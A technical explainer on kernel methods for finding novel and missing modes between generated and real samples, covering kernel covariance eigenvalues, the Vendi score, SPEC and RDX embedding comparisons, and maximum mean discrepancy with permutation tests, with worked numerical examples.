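# Kernel methods for finding novel and missing modes between generated and real samples

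## Two sample sets, their modes and the kernels that compare them

A generative model is a program that learns from examples and produces new images, text or other data of the same sort. To judge one, researchers draw thousands of samples from it and compare them with real data or with the output of a second model. One way to compare them is with kernel methods, which use a function called a kernel to score how similar two samples are. From these pairwise scores, a kernel method can test whether two sets of samples follow the same distribution and find the kinds of sample that one set has and the other lacks.

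Most evaluation reports only a single distance between two sets of samples. The best known, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), turns the samples into vectors with a neural network, fits a Gaussian distribution to each set of vectors and measures the distance between the two Gaussians. That is enough to rank models but is little help in repairing one. Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unveiling Differences in Generative Models* that neither scores nor rankings reveal which types of sample two models produce differently. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text to Image Models* (2025) describes an evolutionary search, not a kernel method, which found that the image generator PixArt depicts wet streets when given prompts about loneliness, a detail that a single distance would not reveal.

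### Four ways for two sets to differ

A mode is a cluster of similar samples, and its frequency is the share of the distribution it makes up. In photographs of dogs, for example, modes may correspond to breeds, poses or backgrounds. The candidate set (papers often call it the test set) is the set to search for novel modes, and the reference set is the one to compare it with. A mode is novel if it is more frequent in the candidate set than in the reference set by a stated factor, the frequency threshold η. A missing mode is a mode of the real data that the generator omits or produces too rarely. To find missing modes, one uses the real data as the candidate set and the generated data as the reference set.

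An invented example with five modes will serve for the calculations.

| Mode | Real data | Generator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | somewhat too frequent |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | somewhat too frequent |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | under-represented by half |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | absent from the generator |
| E | 0 | 0.05 | new in the generator |

When the generator is the candidate set and η = 1, modes A, B and E all count as novel. At η = 1.5, only E does, because A is only 1.25 times as frequent in the generated samples as in the real data, and B about 1.17 times. When the real data is the candidate set and η is still 1.5, the search finds C and D.

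The table shows an absent mode, an under-represented mode and a new mode, but it cannot show a shared mode whose samples have shifted. For example, a generator might produce spaniels as often as they occur in the real data but give all of them fur that is slightly too smooth. A method that only counts modes will miss this fault. A method that is very sensitive to small distances may mistake it for both a missing mode of real spaniels and a new mode of smooth-furred ones.

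A single number combines all of these differences. In the example, 20% of the generator's samples would have to move to another mode to match the real data. A second generator could reproduce B and D perfectly, never produce C, and give C's share to A, for frequencies of 0.60, 0.30, 0, 0.10 and 0. It would also have 20% of its samples in the wrong modes, but it needs examples of C, while the first generator needs examples of D and less of E.

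### Embeddings and kernels

Shifting a photograph slightly to one side changes nearly every pixel value, so pixels are a poor basis for judging similarity. Researchers therefore first pass each sample through a pretrained network and keep the vector it outputs, called the sample's embedding. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, use the image network DINOv2. From here on, x and y stand for embeddings.

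The simplest similarity score for two vectors is their inner product ⟨x, y⟩, which multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues (2016), in *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*, introduce the kernel as a more flexible replacement. A feature map φ sends each x to a new, usually longer vector φ(x), and the kernel is the inner product of the new vectors:

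k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩

Their small example maps a two-dimensional vector (x₁, x₂) to (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂). For x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1), the feature vectors are (1, 4, 2√2) and (9, 1, 3√2), and their inner product is 9 + 4 + 12 = 25. The ordinary inner product ⟨x, y⟩ is 3 + 2 = 5, and its square is also 25. For this feature map, the kernel is the square of the ordinary inner product, so it can be computed without writing out the feature vectors. This shortcut is called the kernel trick. It works for any function k that is symmetric and positive definite, meaning that the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of samples is never negative, for any samples and any weights c. Every such function has a feature map φ for which k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩.

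The trick matters because the most common kernel in this field has a feature map with infinitely many coordinates. It is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two embeddings, and σ is the bandwidth, which sets the distance scale at which two samples stop counting as similar. Identical samples score 1, and the score falls to 0.61 at a distance of σ, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ. (Zhang and colleagues call σ² the bandwidth instead, so a setting copied from one paper to another may need converting.) Because every sample scores 1 against itself, the Gaussian kernel is a normalized kernel, which means that every φ(x) is a vector of length 1 and the kernel value is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors. In feature space, the vectors for similar samples point in nearly the same direction, and those for dissimilar samples are close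 to perpendicular.

### Three summaries of a sample set

The kernel matrix K of n samples is the n × n table whose entry in row i and column j is k(xᵢ, xⱼ), the similarity between xᵢ and xⱼ.

The kernel mean is the average of the feature vectors, μ = (1/n) Σ φ(xᵢ). Its inner product with φ(t) equals the average similarity of any sample t to the set. The kernel determines how much information about the distribution this average keeps. Muandet and colleagues point out that the plain inner product preserves only the ordinary mean, and that the kernel (⟨x, y⟩ + 1)² preserves the first and second moments. With the Gaussian kernel, two different distributions always have different kernel means, so no information about the distribution is lost.

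The kernel covariance is the average of a matrix built from each feature vector:

C = (1/n) Σ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

The product φφᵀ of a column vector with its own transpose is a square matrix. For any vector v of length 1, vᵀCv is the average squared inner product between v and the feature vectors, so it is large when many feature vectors point along v or directly against it.

Unlike the covariance matrix of introductory statistics, C is uncentred, meaning that the mean is not subtracted. This allows its eigenvalues to match the mode frequencies. For example, if a set has two perfectly separate modes with frequencies 0.6 and 0.4, the eigenvalues of C are also 0.6 and 0.4. Centring would change them to 0.48 and 0, neither of which is a mode frequency.

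### Why the eigenvalues are mode frequencies

Multiplying a vector by a matrix normally gives a vector that points somewhere else. An eigenvector is a non-zero vector whose direction survives the multiplication, so that the matrix only stretches or shrinks it (or flips it), and the eigenvalue is the factor. Three samples are enough to show what this has to do with modes. Let two of them be identical and let the third be entirely unlike them. Then

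K = [1 1 0; 1 1 0; 0 0 1]

with semicolons between the rows. Multiply (1/3)K by (1, 1, 0) and the result is (2/3, 2/3, 0), the same direction at two thirds of the length. The vector (0, 0, 1) shrinks to a third, and (1, −1, 0) goes to zero. So the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Two thirds of the samples belong to one kind and one third to the other, and the non-zero entries of each eigenvector mark the samples concerned.

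That calculation used the kernel matrix, which has one row per sample. The kernel covariance has one row per feature, possibly infinitely many, and yet its non-zero eigenvalues are the same. Jalali, Li and Farnia, in *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation of Generative Models in Learning Multi-modal Distributions*, set the connection out with a matrix Φ whose i-th row is φ(xᵢ)ᵀ/√n. Then (1/n)K = ΦΦᵀ and C = ΦᵀΦ. Suppose u is an eigenvector of the first, so that ΦΦᵀu = λu with λ not zero. Multiply both sides by Φᵀ:

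ΦᵀΦ(Φᵀu) = λ(Φᵀu)

So Φᵀu is an eigenvector of C with the same eigenvalue. It cannot be the zero vector, since λu would then be zero as well. The same argument in reverse shows that eigenvectors of C give eigenvectors of K. Φᵀu is a weighted sum of the samples' feature vectors, with weights proportional to the entries of u, so in practice we can find directions in an infinite-dimensional space by working with an n × n matrix.

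Two more facts let us read the eigenvalues as frequencies. The eigenvalues are nonnegative, because vᵀCv is an average of squares. For a normalized kernel they also sum to 1, because the eigenvalues of any square matrix sum to the total of its diagonal entries, and each of the n diagonal entries of (1/n)K is 1/n.

Return now to the five modes, and suppose that they are so tight and so far apart that similarity is 1 within a mode and 0 between modes. All samples of A then share a single feature vector, e_A. The vectors e_A to e_E have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. For the real data, the average over samples becomes a sum over modes:

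C_real = 0.40 e_A e_Aᵀ + 0.30 e_B e_Bᵀ + 0.20 e_C e_Cᵀ + 0.10 e_D e_Dᵀ

Multiplying this by e_A gives 0.40 e_A, because the other vectors are perpendicular to e_A and every term but the first vanishes. So e_A is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is 0.40, the frequency of A. The same holds for the other vectors. The real data have the eigenvalues 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, with 0 in the direction of E, and the generator has 0.50, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, with 0 in the direction of D.

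The kernel matrix K gives the same answer from sample counts. When 100 real samples are sorted by mode, K consists of square blocks of ones with 40, 30, 20 and 10 rows, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying K by a vector that is constant on the A block and zero elsewhere scales the vector by 40, and dividing by 100 gives 0.40.

The kernel mean also contains these frequencies. For example, its inner product with the feature vector of any real sample from C is 0.20. But it is one vector and does not sort the samples into groups. The eigenvectors of the covariance do, and they are as necessary as the eigenvalues. Both sets in the example have an eigenvalue of 0.10, which belongs to D in the real data and to C in the generator, so matching the two sorted lists of eigenvalues would pair the wrong modes. However, if two modes have equal frequency, any mixture of their two directions is also an eigenvector,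 and software may return a mixture.

Real clusters are never perfectly tight, so the eigenvalues only estimate the modes' shares of the samples. With 100 real samples, if different samples of the same mode have a similarity of 0.9 instead of 1, the leading eigenvalue for A falls from 0.40 to 0.361, and the remaining 0.039 is spread over 39 eigenvalues of 0.001 each. Overlap between modes is a bigger problem. If C and D are each perfectly tight but have a similarity of 0.3 to each other, their eigenvalues change from 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.216 and 0.084, and each eigenvector contains some of both modes. How close a real dataset comes to the ideal case depends on the embedding and on σ.

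### From two-sample tests to novelty scores

The kernel mean was used to compare sample sets well before the covariance was. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2006) proposed testing whether two samples come from the same distribution by the distance between their kernel means, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The paper used the test, for example, to check whether gene-activity measurements from two subtypes of cancer could have come from one population, and to find which columns of two databases held the same kind of entry. It did not yet address generated images. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) gave a fuller treatment.

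Eigenvalues entered the evaluation of generative models as a way to measure diversity. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took the idea from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy of species frequencies gives an effective number of species. They put the eigenvalues λᵢ of (1/n)K in the place of the frequencies:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi score is 1 for n identical samples and n for n completely dissimilar ones. The Rényi kernel entropy, introduced by Jalali and colleagues in 2023, is −log Σ λᵢ² in its main form. Its exponential, 1/Σ λᵢ², is also an effective number of modes, but it gives rare modes less weight than the Vendi score does. In the five-mode example, the Vendi score is 3.60 for the real data and 2.99 for the generator, while the exponential of the Rényi kernel entropy is 3.33 and 2.60. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extended the Vendi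 score to a family of scores that differ in their sensitivity to rare items.

Both scores measure the diversity of one set and do not compare two sets. A generator that produces four modes with frequencies of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, none of which occur in the real data, would get the same scores as the real data.

That independence is useful for some purposes. Ospanov, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Scalable Reference-Free Evaluation of Generative Models*, generated pictures of elephants in ordinary and in unusual colours. The unusually coloured set looks clearly more varied, and its Vendi score and Rényi kernel entropy are higher. FID and other scores computed against ordinary photographs of Indian elephants did not reflect the extra variety. Jalali and colleagues also defined a relative version of their entropy that compares two sets, but it measures how much the sets' modes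 overlap, so it does not identify the modes that only one set has.

Spectral novelty scores, introduced in 2024, are designed to detect the modes that differ between two sample sets. Kernel-based Entropic Novelty (KEN) is based on the difference between the kernel covariances of the two sets. Zhang and colleagues developed a faster procedure for the same difference, suitable for datasets the size of ImageNet (1.4 million images). *PromptSplit*, by Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, later applied the covariance difference to prompt-response pairs to find the kinds of prompt on which two models disagree.

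## Collecting the samples and choosing the embedding

A kernel method detects any systematic difference between two sets of embeddings, whether it comes from the generator or from sample collection. Collection errors are easier to prevent than to recognise in the results.

### Drawing the two sets

The mathematics assumes that each set consists of independent draws from one distribution, as Zhang and colleagues state explicitly. Consecutive video frames or several crops of one photograph violate this assumption, and a thousand such images may hold no more information than fifty independent ones. Samples from a generator are independent when each is drawn with a fresh random seed.

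The generator's settings should also stay fixed, because the comparison measures their effects along with the model's. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open CDLM*, a benchmark for text generators, distinguish the distribution a model defines from the one its sampler produces, which also depends on choices such as the temperature and the stopping rule. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, found that the image model DiT produced less varied pictures of each class with a guidance setting of 4 than with 1.5. This setting controls how strongly the class label steers the image.

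If the models take prompts, both should receive the same list. Otherwise, a novel mode of beach scenes may only mean that one list mentioned more beaches. Class labels should be matched too. Stein and colleagues, for example, drew 100,000 images from each model, with equal numbers per class wherever the model accepted labels.

Preprocessing can create false modes too. Real photographs often arrive as compressed files of many sizes, while generated images are usually uncompressed and all one size. If the embedding network responds to compression or resizing, the comparison will pick up these differences as modes. Both sets should therefore go through the same cropping, compression and resizing, and the write-up should include the exact steps. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026), for example, lists the layer that supplies the vector, the input size (such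 as 299 pixels for Inception and 224 for MAE) and the resizing method for each of six embedding networks.

Real datasets often contain accidental duplicates, which inflate the frequency of whatever they show. Stein and colleagues note that the small-image dataset CIFAR10 has many. But when a generator repeats itself, the duplicates are evidence of a fault. Jiang and colleagues copied one passage 512 times and scored the result as if it were a model's output. Both conventional scores improved: perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, fell from 15.14 to 6.43, and the variety of words within each text rose. Removing the duplicates from such a set would leave one good passage and hide the collapse. It is safer to remove only copies introduced during collection, such as a file downloaded twice or a sample generated again from a reused seed, and to keep and count the generator's own.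 Exact matching also misses near-duplicates. In another set from Jiang and colleagues, all 512 texts were different, but they had the same tokens at 986 of their 1,024 positions, and only names and numbers changed.

Finally, part of each set should be held out before anyone looks at the results. A search through many possible modes will always find something unusual in the samples it searched, and only fresh samples can show whether it recurs. Near-copies should stay on the same side of the split so that the held-out samples don't repeat the searched ones. A second set of real data is also useful for comparison, because two real sets never match exactly. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, measured an FID of 1.68 between ImageNet's validation and training images.

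### How many samples it takes to see a mode

Suppose a mode has frequency p. Each independent draw misses it with probability 1 − p, so n draws all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a mode makes up 0.1% of the distribution, a set of 512 independent samples will contain no example of it with probability 0.999⁵¹² ≈ 0.60, even if the generator produces the mode at exactly the right rate.

The same formula bounds the frequency of a mode that is absent from the sample. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. By this result, known as the rule of three, a mode that does not occur in n draws has a frequency below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

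| Draws | Chance of missing a 0.1% mode | Expected examples of it | Upper bound on a mode never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 60% | 0.5 | 0.59% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 3 | 0.10% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 5 | 0.06% |
| 50,000 | practically zero | 50 | 0.006% |

If a mode makes up 0.1% of the real data, its absence from 512 generated samples is no evidence that the generator underproduces it. The generator might even produce it five times too often. If the mode is still absent after 50,000 samples, the generator produces it at less than a tenth of its rate in the real data.

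The rule applies to one mode chosen in advance. If a dataset has 1,000 equally common modes, 5,000 independent draws from a perfect generator will miss about seven of them by chance, and a search for missing modes will find those seven.

One sample is also too few to identify a mode. In a set of n samples, an isolated sample contributes an eigenvalue of about 1/n to the kernel covariance, whether it is the only example of a real mode or an oddity. Comparing frequencies takes even more samples. Suppose a mode has a frequency of 0.1% in both distributions. With 5,000 samples from each, the candidate set will contain at least twice as many examples of the mode as the reference set about 18% of the time. With 50,000 from each, this happens in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons. Zhang and colleagues used at least 50,000 samples for every generative model, which is a sensible size for modes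 this rare.

### A mode exists only relative to an embedding

Collecting more samples does not help if the embedding discards the difference between the real and generated data. For example, a real dataset might contain balls, half of them red and half blue, while the generator makes only red ones. If the embedding ignores colour and gives every ball the same vector, all the distances are zero, every kernel value is 1, and both sets have a single mode with eigenvalue 1. No bandwidth or number of samples will then reveal that the generator is missing the blue balls. If the embedding separates the colours, the real data has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and the generated data has one eigenvalue of 1, which shows that a mode is missing.

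In practice, embeddings rarely ignore a property altogether, but they may give it so little weight that the samples it distinguishes lie close together and a kernel with a wide bandwidth merges them. The properties an embedding emphasizes depend largely on its training. Inception, the network behind FID, was trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. CLIP was trained to match images with their captions, and DINOv2 was trained on images without labels or text.

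Stein and colleagues made the largest comparison of embedding networks against human judgement up to that time. They generated images with 41 models trained on four datasets and collected 207,000 answers from more than 1,000 paid participants, who judged whether single images were real or generated. People found diffusion models' images the hardest to tell from real ones on three of the four datasets, yet generative adversarial networks, an older type of model, often had the better FID. Outside CIFAR10, no common metric computed on Inception features correlated strongly with the human error rate. Agreement was much better with DINOv2 and with a large version of CLIP. Within one embedding, the Fréchet distance and a kernel distance ranked the models almost identically, so changing the distance had little effect compared with changing the embedding.

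Heat maps of the image regions that influenced the Fréchet distance suggest a reason. On portraits, Inception's important regions were mostly outside the face. CLIP's were concentrated on a few main objects or features, while DINOv2's covered the main objects and the general structure of the picture. The researchers recommended DINOv2, but because participants judged the realism of one image at a time, their answers support it as a measure of realism and only indirectly as a way of separating modes.

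Yang and colleagues (2026) give a further reason not to rely on a single embedding. They fine-tuned an image generator to reduce its Fréchet distance to the training images in one embedding, then measured the distance in others. They divided each distance by the distance for real validation images, so 1.00 means the generated images are as close to the training images as the validation images are.

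| Images | Inception | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generator before fine-tuning | 1.98 | 10.13 | 23.30 |
| Fine-tuned on Inception | 0.48 | 7.52 | 21.07 |
| Fine-tuned on DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.11 | 15.83 |

Fine-tuning on Inception made the generated images score closer to the training data than real photographs do, but only in Inception's space. DINOv2 has the same weakness. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator against DINOv2 alone until its distance fell from 1.81 to 1.01 on a similar scale. The generator's typewriters still had implausible keys, although its lizards became hard to tell from photographs.

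A comparison should therefore include at least one embedding that was not used to train the generator. Embeddings related to one used in training may not be fully independent either. *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) evaluates generators with both CLIP and DINOv2 but treats only CLIP as strictly independent, because DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, was used in training.

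The choice of embedding does not always change the ranking. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) reports that CLIP and DINOv3 ranked image-editing methods consistently. A better embedding also does not fix every problem. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that FID still depended on the reference dataset with DINOv2 features. Even when two embeddings rank models identically, they can group the samples differently, which matters more in a search for modes.

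### SPEC: finding what two embeddings group differently

Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, developed a method for finding those differences, Spectral Pairwise Embedding Comparison (SPEC). It uses one set of n samples and two embeddings. Each embedding gives an n × n kernel matrix, K₁ or K₂, and SPEC takes their difference:

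Λ = (1/n)(K₁ − K₂)

The embeddings may have different dimensions, since both matrices have one row and one column per sample. With a normalized kernel, both matrices have ones on the diagonal, so Λ has zeros on its diagonal and its eigenvalues sum to zero. An eigenvector with a large positive eigenvalue indicates a group that the first embedding clusters more strongly than the second, and a large negative eigenvalue indicates the reverse. The samples with the largest entries in an eigenvector show what the group is.

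For example, suppose 2,000 of 10,000 animal photographs show black cats. The first embedding gives any two black cats a similarity of 1, and the second gives them 0. Both give 0 between a black cat and any other animal, and all other similarities are the same under both embeddings. Then the entry of Λ for any two different black cats is 1/10,000, and every other entry is zero. The leading eigenvalue of Λ is 1,999/10,000, or about 0.2, and its eigenvector is constant on the black cats and zero on all other samples.

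The paper's main theorem covers approximate versions of this case. Let I be the group and Iᶜ the remaining samples. There are two conditions:

- The first embedding separates the group from the rest. The block of (1/n)K₁ with rows in I and columns in Iᶜ has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of at most ε₁.
- The second embedding groups these samples only weakly. The block of (1/n)K₂ with rows and columns in I has no eigenvalue above ε₂.

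Because K₂ is a kernel matrix, the second condition also limits the similarity between the group and the rest in the second embedding. Λ is therefore close to a matrix with separate blocks for I and Iᶜ, and its eigenvectors tend to lie in one block or the other. A corollary makes this precise. If an eigenvalue of Λ exceeds every eigenvalue of the Iᶜ block by at least γ, the part of its unit-length eigenvector that falls outside the group has length at most

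2√(ε₁² + ε₂) / γ

In the black-cat example, ε₁ is 0, ε₂ is 0.0001 and γ is about 0.2, so the bound is 0.1. But if the second embedding gives the black cats a similarity of just 0.1 to one another, ε₂ rises to about 0.02 and the bound to about 1.6, which is too large to restrict a vector of length 1, even though the eigenvector still picks out exactly the black cats. The guarantee is therefore much weaker than the method's performance in this example, and the main evidence for SPEC is its experiments.

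The theorem does not cover the coloured balls. In an example with two red balls and two blue ones, the first embedding separates the colours and the second ignores them. The theorem requires the second embedding to scatter the red balls, but here it merges them with the blue ones. Λ has an eigenvalue of 0.5 with eigenvector (1, 1, −1, −1), so the difference between the embeddings appears as a contrast between positive and negative entries. Someone who inspects only the largest positive entries will see one colour and may not notice that the first embedding separates the two colours while the second does not.

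Jalali and colleagues ran SPEC on several datasets with a Gaussian kernel. The results bear directly on the choice between CLIP and DINOv2:

- On 15,000 animal faces, DINOv2 formed clusters of black cats and of black-and-white cats that CLIP did not. For each cluster, the researchers averaged the top four images and measured the similarity of eight others to that average, four from the cluster and four chosen at random. DINOv2 placed the cluster's members first, whereas CLIP placed some random cats above them.
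- On photographs from ten ImageNet classes with words printed over them, CLIP grouped the images by the words and DINOv2 by the visual content.
- On photographs of dogs, DINOv2 grouped mainly by breed and CLIP by posture.
- On 70,000 portraits, CLIP was better at grouping children, and DINOv2 at grouping people in graduation caps or sunglasses.

The cat result is the closest of these to the colour example. It suggests that DINOv2 gives coat colour more weight than CLIP does, but the check covered only eight images per cluster and does not show that CLIP ignores colour. The dog result may matter most for comparing generators. If a generator omits a breed, the missing mode is more likely to show up in DINOv2, and if it never produces images of dogs lying down, the missing mode is more likely to show up in CLIP.

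The researchers also used the largest absolute eigenvalue of Λ as a penalty while fine-tuning CLIP, to bring its clusters closer to DINOv2's. The ImageNet accuracy of a simple classifier on CLIP's features then rose from 67.20% to 73.93%, compared with 78.99% for DINOv2. Some of the differences that SPEC measures therefore seem to matter for recognising objects.

### Comparing embeddings by rank

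*Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) uses nearest neighbours for the same task. For each sample, its method (RDX) ranks all the others by distance in each embedding. Ranks need no bandwidth and do not depend on an embedding's scale. For each pair of samples, RDX subtracts the rank in one embedding from the rank in the other and divides by the smaller rank, so disagreements about close neighbours count most. Ranks of 1 and 101 give −100, while ranks of 500 and 600 give only −0.2. After limiting the extreme values, RDX clusters the samples that only one embedding places close together and shows each cluster as a small grid of images.

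To test RDX on a known difference, Kondapaneni and colleagues described bird photographs with 112 scores for visible traits, then deleted the score for spotted wings. RDX showed that the reduced description mixed birds with and without spots. A standard method that extracts concepts from each representation separately gave nearly identical results for the full and reduced descriptions. RDX's memory use grows with the square of the number of samples, and the experiments used up to about 5,000. SPEC's computing time grows linearly with the number of samples if its kernel features have a fixed, finite length.

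Both methods find only disagreements between two embeddings, so they miss differences in colour if neither embedding registers it. A more direct check is to recolour a few hundred images and measure how far their embeddings move, relative to the usual distance between two different images. If they barely move, that embedding is the wrong one for finding modes that differ in colour.

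## Testing whether the two sets differ: maximum mean discrepancy

Once both sets are embedded, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures their difference as the distance between their kernel means. A permutation test then shows whether this distance is larger than expected if both sets came from the same distribution.

### The distance between two kernel means

The name comes from a definition in terms of functions. Let P and Q be the distributions behind the two sets, and let f be a function that gives each sample a number, such as the brightness of a photograph. If P and Q are equal, f has the same average under both. Gretton and colleagues therefore look for the function whose two averages differ most. They cannot allow every function, because some function will always separate two finite sets of distinct samples perfectly. They restrict the search to functions of the form f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩,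 where w is a vector of length at most 1 in feature space. For such a function, the difference between the averages is ⟨w, μ_P − μ_Q⟩. This is largest when w points in the direction of μ_P − μ_Q, and it then equals the length of that vector:

MMD = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖

The function that attains the maximum is the witness function, which also helps to find the samples responsible for a difference.

Squaring the length gives three inner products:

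MMD² = ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ + ⟨μ_Q, μ_Q⟩ − 2⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩

The inner product of two averages is the average of the inner products, and the inner product of two feature vectors is a kernel value. So ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ is the expected similarity E k(x, x′) of two independent draws from P, and the formula becomes

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2E k(x, y)

where x and x′ come from P, and y and y′ from Q. In words, MMD² is the average similarity within P plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between them.

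The five-mode example shows how this works. When similarity is 1 within a mode and 0 between modes, E k(x, x′) is the probability that two draws land in the same mode. For the real data, this is 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.30. For the generator it is 0.385, and for one draw from each it is 0.325. MMD² is therefore 0.30 + 0.385 − 0.65 = 0.035. The same number comes from squaring the differences in frequency and adding them up:

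(+0.10)² + (+0.05)² + (−0.10)² + (−0.10)² + (+0.05)² = 0.035

The sum doesn't depend on which modes the differences belong to. A generator with frequencies of 0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 also has an MMD² of 0.035, but it produces too little of A and B instead of omitting D and producing C half as often as in the real data, as the original generator does. Squaring also gives more weight to errors concentrated in a few modes. The earlier generator that never produces C has an MMD² of 0.08, even though both it and the original generator have 20% of their samples in the wrong modes.

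### Kernels that miss some differences

MMD is zero whenever P and Q are equal. A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when P and Q are equal. Gaussian kernels are characteristic, and so are Laplace kernels, which fall off exponentially with distance.

With a polynomial kernel, the MMD can be 0 even when the two distributions differ. A cubic kernel such as (xy + 1)³ compares only the first three moments, which determine the mean, variance and skewness. Suppose the embedding is a single number, half the real samples lie at −1 and half at +1, and the generator puts half its samples at 0 and a quarter at each of −√2 and +√2. Both sets have mean 0, variance 1 and no skewness, so the cubic kernel gives an MMD of exactly 0, although the real data have two modes and the generator has three, with none in common.

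The Fréchet distance in FID has a similar weakness, because it uses only the mean and covariance. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) compared a Gaussian with a mixture of four Gaussians that were gradually moved apart while the mixture's overall mean and covariance were kept fixed. The Fréchet distance stayed at 0, while an MMD with a Gaussian kernel rose at every step.

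A characteristic kernel guarantees only that MMD is not zero when the distributions differ. The value may still be too small to distinguish from chance with the samples available.

### Estimating MMD from samples

The obvious estimate replaces each expectation with an average over all pairs in the data, including pairs of a sample with itself. With a Gaussian kernel, those pairs always have a similarity of 1, so the estimate is too high on average. In the five-mode example, a perfect generator would have a true MMD² of 0, but with 100 samples in each set the estimate would average 0.014.

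Leaving out the self-pairs removes this bias. For m samples from P and n from Q, the unbiased estimator is

MMD²ᵤ = Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / m(m−1) + Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / n(n−1) − 2 Σ_{i,j} k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / mn

This estimate can be negative, even though a squared distance cannot. If the true value is 0, an estimator that is right on average must sometimes fall below it. Rounding negative estimates up to zero brings the bias back. Duplicating the samples also biases the estimate, because the formula then counts a sample and its copy as two different samples with a similarity of 1.

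FID has no unbiased estimator. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) compares the training and test images of CIFAR-10, which should hardly differ. With 2,000 images from each, an unbiased estimate of MMD was almost always close to 0. The FID estimate was still about 8.1 with 10,000 images, and was still falling as the sample size grew. The bias also varies from model to model. In one constructed example with 2,048-dimensional vectors, FID computed from 50,000 samples reliably ranked two models in the wrong order. The FID estimates barely varied between repetitions, so repeating them did not reveal the error.

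An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) advises readers to check the embedding network, reference set and number of clips used to compute a reported distance before they trust a ranking.

### The permutation test

An estimate of 0.002 may reflect a real difference or mere chance, depending on the kernel, the data and the number of samples. The permutation test finds the chance level from the data themselves:

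1. Fix the embedding, the kernel and the significance level, for example 0.05.
2. Compute the estimate for the two sets as collected.
3. Pool all the samples, shuffle them and split them at random into two sets of the original sizes. Compute the estimate again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, for instance 999.
5. Count the shuffles whose estimate is at least as large as the original one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

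If P and Q are equal, the labels "real" and "generated" carry no information, so the original split is just another random split. Its estimate is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds whatever the shape of the distributions. Adding 1 in step 5 counts the original split as one of the possible splits. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the p-value therefore cannot fall below 1/(number of shuffles + 1), which is 0.001 for 999 shuffles.

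Consider three real samples, all from mode A, and three generated samples, all from mode B. With a kernel that equals 1 for two samples from the same mode and 0 otherwise, the estimate is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, the largest possible value. There are 20 ways to split the six samples into two labelled sets of three. Two of them, the original split and the same split with the labels swapped, give 2. Each of the other 18 puts two samples of one mode with one of the other in each set, and gives 1/3 + 1/3 − 8/9 = −2/9. The 20 values average exactly 0, as expected for an unbiased estimator when labels are assigned at random. The p-value is 2/20 = 0.1, so with three samples on each side even complete separation is not significant at the 0.05 level. With four on each side there are 70 splits, and the p-value drops to 2/70, about 0.03.

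Each shuffle takes little computation because it only regroups the entries of a kernel matrix computed once for the pooled samples. If 1,000 images are frames from 20 videos, the shuffle has to move whole videos, because moving single frames would underestimate the chance level.

Gretton and colleagues also give thresholds that hold for any pair of distributions and need no resampling. With 1,000 samples per set and a Gaussian kernel, the tighter threshold is an MMD² of about 0.024, self-pairs included. In the five-mode example, a perfect generator would exceed 0.004 only about 5% of the time, so the general threshold is about six times higher than needed. This is why most researchers resample.

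A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. No test can guarantee a minimum power against every possible difference at a fixed sample size, and Gretton and colleagues prove this with a construction that resembles a memorising generator. Suppose a generator has stored a million independent real photographs and returns one at random each time. Its distribution is very different from the real one because it can produce only those photographs. But 1,000 draws from it contain no repeats about 61% of the time, and those draws are then 1,000 independent real photographs, which no test can distinguish from another set of real photographs.

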